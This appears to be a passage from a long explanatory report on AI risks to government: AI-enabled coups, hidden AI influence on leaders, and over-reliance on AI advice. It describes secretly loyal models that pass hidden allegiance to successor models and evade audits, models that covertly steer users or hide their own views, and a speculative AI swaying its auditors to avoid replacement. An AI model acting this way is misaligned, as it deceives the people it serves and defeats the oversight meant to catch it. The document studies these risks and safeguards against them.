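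In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that an American president could push openly for an army of machines loyal to the president. The president is commander-in-chief, and drones have never checked whether an order is lawful before following it. Davidson believes the Constitution is meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he was not confident that its literal text would forbid such an army. He thinks loyal machines making up a tenth of the force would be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing in the confusion.

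Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. If AI could do the work of civil servants cheaply, a leader could pursue every opponent for the minor offences that officials normally overlook, and there would be no human clerks to leak the plan to a newspaper.

A leader who cannot misuse AI openly might do it secretly. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is the head of an AI company whose research staff are AI systems. He could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, without any human engineer needing to know, until some of them design or run weapons for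 the army.

Parts of this already exist in crude form. According to the position paper, researchers can train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that go undetected in audits based only on the models' answers. It also reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That resembles the behaviour of Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which users in July 2025 saw searching for Musk's posts. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match the company's views. If so, a bias towards one person can arise without anyone planning it. The case also shows that outsiders can quickly notice such a bias when it is not subtle.

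A secret loyalty good enough for a coup would be much harder to build. Davidson listed several obstacles in the AXRP interview. Someone may keep a copy of the model and examine it years later with better tools. A general-purpose model probably won't control drones directly, so the loyalty would have to be passed on to hundreds of specialised systems while military engineers check the designs. The plotter must also trust that the model is not deceiving him too. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) also thinks defenders have structural advantages, although work remains to be done. Open loyalty therefore seems the more pressing danger, since it needs political strength but no technical breakthrough.

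### Exclusive access and the release of Claude Mythos

The remaining mechanism Forethought describes is exclusive access to powerful AI. If a few executives or officials had systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design, they could break into the army's machines, outmanoeuvre their opponents or secretly build weapons. They might also take over an AI adviser that most officers rely on and use it to tell those officers that the coup has already succeeded. Davidson was unsure that exclusive access would be enough by itself, and thought its most obvious use would be to work out how to get loyal AI into the government and the army.

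The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed this part of the debate. Anthropic gave the model to defenders including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase under a scheme called Project Glasswing. A forum post from the following month, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, argued that such a model reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a decisive moment. It also argued that a private company was now deciding who could defend themselves against a threat on the scale of a state, without agreed criteria or democratic accountability. The post described Anthropic's behavior as responsible, but as a poor substitute for rules.

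A reader compared the model to the radio station in the Libyan coup of 1969, an asset that anyone seeking power would want to hold. The reader predicted that Anthropic would either come under the control of some political actor, try to seize power itself or lose its monopoly. Of the three, the loss of the monopoly has progressed fastest so far, as an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared about five months later. This is reassuring about exclusive access at the present pace of progress, but five months could be a very long lead if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically.

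Releasing everything to the public at once would reduce the risk of a coup but help the criminals and terrorists whom restricted access is meant to stop. Forethought instead recommends sharing dangerous abilities with several independent parties. For hacking abilities, it recommends starting with those who secure critical systems. Glasswing did roughly this, but Forethought also wants several parties to monitor how the access is used.

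### Cheaper repression

Rulers also need people to watch the population. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. People had to read the letters, listen to the tapes and write up the files. Software can now do much of that work, which makes surveillance cheaper and means it involves fewer workers who might object to it.

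The best-documented example is in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people as suspicious. Official documents that journalists published in 2019 show that in one week in June 2017, the system flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps, which the documents call "education and training".

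Xinjiang's policing platform searched the records of millions of people at a speed human investigators could hardly have matched. Police still had to question and detain people, and the region hired tens of thousands of extra officers. Xinjiang therefore shows that software reduces the work of selecting victims, but not that a state can do without people willing to arrest them.

Democracies could use similar methods within the law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that the American government can, without a warrant, buy data about ordinary people from brokers and use AI to assemble it into a profile of each person (Tom's Hardware, *US judge sides with Anthropic*). Until recently, people had some privacy that the law did not give them, because combining such data took so much work.

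### How likely is it?

In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will build the most powerful AI, that the heads of those companies will face few checks, and that the government could take control of the technology if it tried. It is less certain that an executive would decide to do something egregious and that the plan would work. Davidson suggested 40 per cent for each of two such steps, which multiply to 16 per cent, and the uncertainty of the other steps lowers the total further. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the government.

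In Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a transcript of another interview, Davidson again put the risk of a coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, this time over 30 years, compared with around 2 per cent without AI. He gave these figures because he expected rapid progress in AI, saw no interest in regulating the companies, and thought the country was doing badly at constraining its president.

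The estimate shows how the argument fits together but is weak evidence that the danger is large. The researcher who made it has spent more time on the question than almost anyone, and presumably chose the question because he finds it worrying. The estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the two doubtful steps had a 20 per cent chance each, their product would be 4 per cent.

### Objections

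Armies automate slowly because they test equipment for years and generals have their own reasons to keep human soldiers. Forethought also expects this caution, but fears that a war or an arms race would cut it short. Some of its scenarios don't require a robot army. For example, an elected leader could use AI to win elections and harass opponents. But the easiest coup to imagine depends on machines that can hold a capital city. Voters and legislators would see those machines arriving, and slow automation would give them time to set rules.

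Courts, legislatures, opposition parties and competing companies will also have AI, and could use it to expose a plot. Davidson replies that equally good AI does not give them equal power. They cannot install their own software on the army's robots, and an opposition party's AI can recommend a decision but has no legal authority to make it. This argument holds for open loyalty, where the leader's advantage comes from his office. It is weaker for exclusive access, as long as competitors are only months behind.

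Hadshar discusses a broader version of this objection in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. The broader objection is that almost everybody would lose if a handful of people took control, so almost everybody has a reason to prevent it. Hadshar replies that events may move too fast for institutions built to work at human speed, that people may mistake a permanent seizure of power for ordinary corruption, and that AI could make many influential people rich enough not to resist. She thinks power could even become concentrated gradually, without a coup.

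A more theoretical objection is based on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. A coup therefore succeeds when its leaders convince everyone that it already has, which is why plotters rush to the radio station. If Singh is right, better weapons matter less than the Forethought argument assumes, and a plotter with superb AI could still fail because nobody believed he would win. The Moscow coup fits this account, since Soviet television news showed Yeltsin defying the plotters from the top of a tank.

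Davidson accepts Singh's theory but draws the opposite conclusion. A minority can win if it looks like a majority, and AI could help it look like one, for instance by hacking military communications. Singh's theory also applies less as robots make up more of an army, because it describes people who guess what their comrades will do, and a robot that just follows orders doesn't guess.

Talk of coups could also backfire. A politician who believes that control of an AI company could be used to seize the country has a motive to put allies in charge of one, and can call this a precaution. Davidson concedes part of this point. He finds that "coup" sounds like an accusation, and often prefers to speak of "system integrity" and checks and balances. Forethought adds that even powerful people should want safeguards, because they cannot know who would win. This argument probably won't persuade a leader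 who is confident of winning.

### Safeguards

Forethought recommends rules requiring AI systems to follow the law, refuse to help with a coup, and never give one person command of enough military force to carry out a coup. Developers could train their models to follow these rules, and companies could write them into contracts with governments.

A dispute in 2026 tested the contracts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted its military business, and Anthropic sued. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the government could not punish Anthropic for its refusal, but the ruling left the Pentagon free to use another supplier (Popular AI, *The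 Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later an appeals court upheld a separate designation under a different law, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic acted rather like the officials who resigned under Nixon, and the Pentagon, like Nixon, could look for someone more willing. The Pentagon also had a serious argument, reported in TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. Davidson himself says it is not really legitimate for companies to constrain a government. Legislation would avoid that problem, but a leader with a loyal majority could repeal it.

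Training AI to obey the law has problems too. In a constitutional crisis, the two sides disagree about what the law is, and the AI would have to choose between them. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, also worried about obeying the law too strictly, since the United States was founded by an illegal act. Davidson agreed that automating an army means deciding in advance which side it will support in a constitutional crisis.

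Audits are meant to catch hidden loyalties before a model goes into use. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own methods on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three and wrongly accused neither of the others. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and a plotter would train a model to do so. Audits also depend on the auditor's willingness to look. The newsletter Policy Gradients notes that the American institutions able to evaluate frontier models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to search for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but no reason to search for loyalty to the executive itself. Giving legislatures and courts their own auditors would help.

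The last main proposal is to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. One company's system could operate a robot while another's had the power to shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both. This fails if both suppliers used the same developer's AI to design their products. Having several suppliers can protect a government from a treacherous company, but it does little against a head of state who openly demands obedience, because the government can more easily replace a supplier that refuses. Hadshar warns that safeguards against particular kinds of power grab may shift the danger from one actor to another without reducing it.

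## Hidden influence on decision-makers

A leader who has no wish to harm anyone can still start a war or ignore an epidemic because of bad advice. If the advice comes from an AI system, the leader remains in charge and approves every step, but the system has helped to form the very judgment that is supposed to check it. The argument that this could end in disaster runs as follows:

1. Leaders and their staff take advice from AI systems, or soon will.
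2. These systems can change people's decisions without their noticing.
3. The change can be big enough to matter and still escape detection.
4. One system can advise many leaders at once, so they may all make the same mistake.
5. So AI could contribute to a catastrophe through leaders who mean well and believe they are deciding for themselves.

Most of the evidence concerns the second premise.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

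An adviser can inform a minister by giving her the facts that bear on her decision, whichever conclusion they support, or try to persuade her of a particular conclusion. *LLM Wardens* (2026) uses a definition that divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on sound arguments, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases in people's thinking.

Manipulation doesn't require lying. For example, a briefing could list four true reasons to bomb a suspected missile site but leave out a report that the site is probably a fertiliser plant.

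Hidden influence overlaps with manipulation, but it can happen without anyone intending it. Influence is hidden if the person doesn't notice it and would object if they did. A minister can discount advice from someone she knows favours air strikes, but she has no reason to discount advice from a system she believes is neutral.

### Where the influence comes from

Whoever controls an AI system can give it instructions that its users never see. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the remarks were out of place. A more careful manipulator would have the chatbot raise the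 subject only where it was relevant, or train the model to be secretly loyal to them.

Training can also lead a model to influence people without anyone planning it. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 questions with no agreed answer to six models. They made each model pick a side, then posed as a user who leaned one way or the other and asked it to help think the question through. When the user leaned against the model's pick, 46 per cent of the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent when the two agreed. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85 per cent did not mention that the model had a view of its own.

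On public policy, three of the six models mostly went along with the user, two reached no verdict, and Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view. All six could argue either side at full strength when asked, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to how companies trained the models, deliberately or not.

A slanted reply does harm only if someone acts on it, and people sometimes do. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had people divide a public budget among four areas of government after talking to a model with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that participants moved money in the direction of the model's bias whatever their own politics, and largely without realising it.

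The third possible source is a goal of the system's own, such as avoiding replacement by a newer model. A system with such a goal might try to sway the people who audit it. Nobody has documented a system steering a government for its own reasons, so this possibility is much more speculative than the other two.

### How advice steers a decision

The simplest method is to choose what to report. A leader who reads a two-page summary of a thousand pages cannot see what was left out. The AI can also frame the information it includes. A rescue plan described as saving 90 of 100 hostages sounds better than the same plan described as one in which ten die.

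A forecast alone can change what people do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a box containing one dollar and a second box containing either three dollars or nothing. They told people that an AI had already put the three dollars in the second box only if it predicted they would leave the first. Because the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only the second. Yet in the larger of two experiments, more than 40 per cent of people left the certain dollar, compared with about 15 per cent when a random device had filled the box. The AI made no recommendation and in fact predicted nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether leaving the dollar is a mistake. In a related test with everyday scenarios, supposed predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than those by AI.

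Flattery can make a bad plan seem good, and knowing about this effect may not protect people from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real personal conflicts with a chatbot. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it. But the label did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make peace.

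A system can also make false claims, or claims that nobody can check before the decision is due, such as a forecast of how an enemy will react to a blockade.

The clearest evidence that hidden aims can change decisions comes from an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers an objective that users could not see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reports that the odds of people choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, although they still rated the advisers as helpful. If one person in five would choose badly without the hidden objective, a fivefold rise in the odds means that more than half would choose badly with it.

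### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on chatbots and political opinion. They involved nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to persuade participants of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's side. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

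Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Making a model ten times as large added only about 1.6 points, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to people's values. Developers outside large companies can also build persuasive AI. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, then used it to choose among a small free model's drafts. This made the small model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

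The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of their factual claims were accurate, but when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to fill its arguments with information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of the claims it produced were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

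In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. After coaching, the debaters could match an AI that the researchers had limited to writing as briefly and slowly as a person, so the AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides.

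People in these conversations were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt it had lied. However, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

Getting people to act can take a different approach from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If leaders respond in the same way, an AI adviser might be able to get a hawkish president to do what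 he was already considering without changing his views.

In all these experiments, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez and colleagues tested secret persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in one group argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

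Eight weeks of the secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, the secret campaign would have shifted support by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Four in ten people in the secret group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to bring it up more often. Those who did encounter it shifted their views only slightly more than average, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the slanted chatbot as a little more biased and were less keen to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers. These results are substantial evidence against the more alarming forecasts about elections, although a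 one-point shift could decide a close vote.

### Does flattery push people to extremes?

Many people worry about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. A leader who asks a chatbot about a reckless idea might hear it praised and become more reckless. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,500 Americans and 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. For each task, people first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with an AI for about three minutes.

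The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that it would drive such people apart. When the researchers made the chatbot even more sycophantic, the convergence largely disappeared, but people ended up no further apart than those who had decided alone.

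Conlon and Schwardmann think that people picked up useful information from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat made people more accurate. The study is good evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy generally makes people more extreme. But its participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier, whereas a president may have campaigned on a policy for years. The result also concerns the gap between two groups, so it would not reveal a slant that moved both in the same direction.

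Convergence also has a drawback when one system advises many people. Moving opponents toward the same view improves their decisions if the advice is sound, but makes them more likely to make the same error if it is wrong.

### From the public to leaders

Leaders differ from these volunteers in ways that should protect them. They know more about the issues, and in the contest with human experts, AI's advantage was smaller among better-informed people (5.4 points, against 7.0 for the less informed). Their staff check what they read, and their rivals look for mistakes. Most major government decisions also require several people to agree.

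Other differences make leaders more exposed. The secret campaign on basic income was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. A minister who asks a system whether to close the border has raised the subject herself, and she may return to it for days. She is more like the people in Sabour's experiment, who wanted help with a decision and got it from an adviser with a hidden aim. Her staff protect her less if they used the same system to write the briefing.

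None of the experiments described so far tested officials. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) examines AI as an adviser to legislators, but it tests only the models. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested civil servants in the Netherlands and found no sign that they followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert, but that experiment tested for automation bias, and the advice had no hidden purpose. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a covertly slanted AI changes the decisions of serving ministers, generals or their senior staff. The effect on them could be far smaller than on the public, or larger.

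### A shift too small to notice

Suppose an AI adviser raises the chance that a leader approves a certain kind of proposal from 50 to 52 per cent. The adviser then changes one in fifty of those decisions. To detect this, someone would have to compare decisions made with and without the adviser, and the two groups would differ somewhat by chance anyway.

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect. These standards correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the size of each group:

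n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800

A leader who made one such decision every working day would need about 39 years to fill one group and another 39 to fill the other, so no leader could notice the shift from experience. Even with 2,566 people in their final survey, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish their one-point shift in the hypothetical vote from zero.

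If 10,000 officials in a government each made one such decision per working day, the same shift would change about 50,000 decisions a year. But the government could detect the slant fairly easily by withholding the adviser from half of those officials and comparing the two groups' decisions. Two days of data would be enough, provided the decisions were similar.

Testing the system directly would be easier still, since an auditor can ask it the same question thousands of times. With open-weight models, auditors can also examine internal activity. Pradhan and colleagues used one such model's internal activity to predict, with 88 per cent accuracy, which side it would pick, even though its advice on public policy almost always followed the user. Counting manipulative phrases would be less useful. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* reports that, in a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues,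 how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Any audit could miss a slant that appears only for one user or one subject.

A two-point shift in routine decisions might be unfair and expensive, but it would not be a catastrophe, and the same shift in a single decision about war would add only a little to a risk that was already high. To cause a catastrophe, hidden influence would probably have to be much stronger at a rare and critical moment, such as a nuclear crisis, or push many leaders the same way at the same time.

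### Rulers have always had bad advisers

Courtiers, lobbyists and intelligence services misled rulers long before computers existed. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, whom Western agencies later code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his reports to the Americans but gave them little access to him, and some officers on both sides doubted his story. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the story to the United Nations Security Council as an eyewitness account. The United States invaded Iraq the following month. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that nearly all the American intelligence on the mobile laboratories had come from Curveball and that he had made it up. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down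 Saddam Hussein.

The case supports the sceptics in two ways. First, one human liar contributed to the argument for a war that killed more than a hundred thousand people, and a large staff of analysts did not stop him. Second, it is unclear how much difference he made, since President Bush's government had other reasons for the invasion and might well have gone ahead without him. Anyone who blames a future war on an AI adviser will face the same uncertainty.

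AI most changes the number of people one adviser can reach. A human adviser usually serves one leader, whose rivals have advisers of their own. An AI company can advise a president, the opposition, the newspapers and a neighbouring country's government on the same afternoon. Rivalry normally exposes bad advice because rivals rely on different sources, and that protection weakens if they all consult the same model. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could still favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

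The severity of this risk depends on how many leaders rely on the same supplier. The six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested disagreed enough that leaders using different ones would not all be swayed in the same direction. A model is also easier to examine than a human adviser or informant, because investigators can question it ten thousand times under identical conditions, which they could never have done with the informant Curveball.

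### Can personal AI assistants filter out manipulation?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, expects technology to solve the problem. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct his argument from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast:

1. An AI that tries to persuade people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart.
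2. These assistants will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
3. Countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history.
4. Advances in AI spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead.
5. So people can manage the danger of persuasion by AI.

The fourth premise has held up fairly well so far, as open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. The first two are plausible when the manipulation comes from outside, such as from a foreign government's chatbots or a lobbyist's automated messages, but they fail when the assistant itself is slanted. An assistant that decides what a leader sees is an ideal place for hidden influence because whoever controls it would have no filter to get past.

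The comparison with spam is also too optimistic. Spam filters improve because users recognise and report junk mail, but people can't report influence they haven't noticed. The assistant would also have to do more than give warnings, since the warning labels achieved little in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Even an honest assistant can fail to protect a person from manipulation if others can predict what it will say. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses an adviser who knows what a person's AI assistant will recommend and exaggerates in the opposite direction to offset it. Suppose a minister thinks a dam will cost 100 million, and her assistant agrees. If she gives equal weight to her own estimate, the assistant's and the adviser's, an adviser who wants her to settle on 110 million can say 130. In this model, an assistant she always consults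 gives her no protection. The adviser misses his target only when he cannot be sure whether she will consult it. If he says 130 expecting her to consult it and she doesn't, she averages 100 and 130 and settles on 115.

The model assumes that the minister doesn't find 130 suspicious, but a good assistant might help her notice that something is wrong. Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a small forecasting game with 69 people, who gave weight to all three sources. When the personal assistant was wrong, an adviser who offset its error improved people's final forecasts but didn't fully correct them. This adviser was trying to help, but a dishonest one could use the same technique. When people had to take an extra step to get the assistant's advice, some never did.

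A more promising version of LeCun's idea is to consult several assistants from different companies. If their answers differ, the leader knows to investigate, and a manipulator would have to predict or corrupt them all. Comparing answers would not expose a slant that all the models had picked up from similar training data. It also takes time, and a leader who already trusts the first answer has little reason to ask for a second.

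## Over-reliance on AI advice

An honest AI adviser with no hidden aim can still lead people into disaster if it makes a mistake and nobody checks. Its supervisors mean well, and they stop looking because the system is usually right. People who worry about this reason in five steps:

1. People check a system less once it has proved reliable.
2. They therefore miss some of the mistakes it still makes.
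3. After years of relying on it, they may lose the skill to spot its mistakes or to do the work without it.
4. When many institutions use the same system, one mistake can reach all of them at once.
5. So an accurate system and well-meaning supervisors could together contribute to a catastrophe.

Experiments support the first two steps fairly well. The evidence for the third is mixed, and the case for the last two rests mostly on reasoning and on failures of simpler software.

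### Trusting too much and too little

Relying on a machine is reasonable when its accuracy justifies the trust. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 per cent of her patients correctly, and a program diagnoses 90 per cent correctly. If she cannot tell which of the program's answers are wrong, she should follow it every time, even though one patient in ten will get a wrong diagnosis. But if the program diagnoses only 60 per cent of children correctly and she follows it for them too, she is over-relying on it.

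Automation bias includes both acting on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem the machine failed to flag (an error of omission). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, in which participants acted on false alerts and overlooked dangers the software had not flagged. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors.

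In its review of earlier research, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes novices as prone to over-reliance and experts as prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Experienced radiologists, for example, are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. But expertise does not fully protect against automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians who used a leading language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

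People may not notice when they rely too much on an AI system. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when it had led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Why accuracy can reduce checking

In 2016 David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). A likely reason is that checking takes effort, and people who keep finding nothing wrong come to see that effort as wasted, while frequent mistakes keep them alert. The review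 compared steady with varying accuracy, so it does not show that every improvement in a system makes people more careless.

The number of mistakes that get past a reviewer is the number of recommendations, multiplied by the share that are wrong and by the share of those that the reviewer misses. The following figures are invented:

| | Recommendations | Wrong | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
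| 98% accurate, alert reviewers | 1,000 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 |
| 99.5% accurate, relaxed reviewers | 1,000 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 4 |
| The same, at five times the volume | 5,000 | 25 | 5 (20%) | 20 |

The better system makes a quarter as many mistakes, but the reviewers have become less attentive, so just as many get through as before. If they had stayed alert, only one mistake per thousand recommendations would have got through. Their managers may not notice the problem, because the reviewers now report one mistake per thousand where they used to report sixteen, which makes the organisation look much safer.

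Whether the higher volume does harm depends on what would have happened to the other 4,000 cases without the system. If people would have decided them and got 2 per cent wrong, they would have made 80 mistakes, where the system makes only 16. But if the extra cases are air strikes that nobody would otherwise have ordered, all 16 mistakes are additional harm.

Some organisations plant extra mistakes for reviewers to catch. Airport scanners, for example, sometimes add a false image of a weapon to a picture of someone's luggage, which keeps screeners attentive and measures how much they miss. Telling people about over-reliance, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would have providers do, may not be enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that the remedies tested by then, including those designed to encourage checking, had achieved little.

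### The West Point experiment

Armies increasingly use decision-support systems, software that gathers information and recommends actions to a person who makes the formal decision. To test how future officers respond to such advice, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same experiment in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, were 25 or younger, and had attended university.

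Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. The last five rounds were harder, and some hid one of the three features entirely.

In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave a first answer, then received a recommendation and could change their mind. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been through extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. In the ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

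To measure automation bias and algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The percentages above appear to be shares of all decisions, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent.

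The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. About half the advice was right, so if people rejected right advice in 45 per cent of all decisions, they must have rejected it about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. People counted as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the figure probably includes many who had agreed with the AI from the start. If so, the experiment provides little evidence of how common algorithm aversion is.

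The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their analysis, a person's background in AI did not predict how often they followed wrong advice.

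The result has other limits as evidence about officers at war. The cadets were students who received a little course credit for a survey that took about twelve minutes, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The samples were surveyed three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Identifying an aircraft from three features is much simpler than judging whether a building is a military target. In the practice rounds, the public chose correctly 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, although the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

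The experiment also did not test what happens when a system is almost always right. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, and participants had only ten rounds to get used to it. An officer who has seen a system succeed a thousand times might be much less careful than the participants were.

### When the machine is right

The strongest reason to rely on AI is that it can be much better than the people who supervise it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On simulated versions of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored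 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

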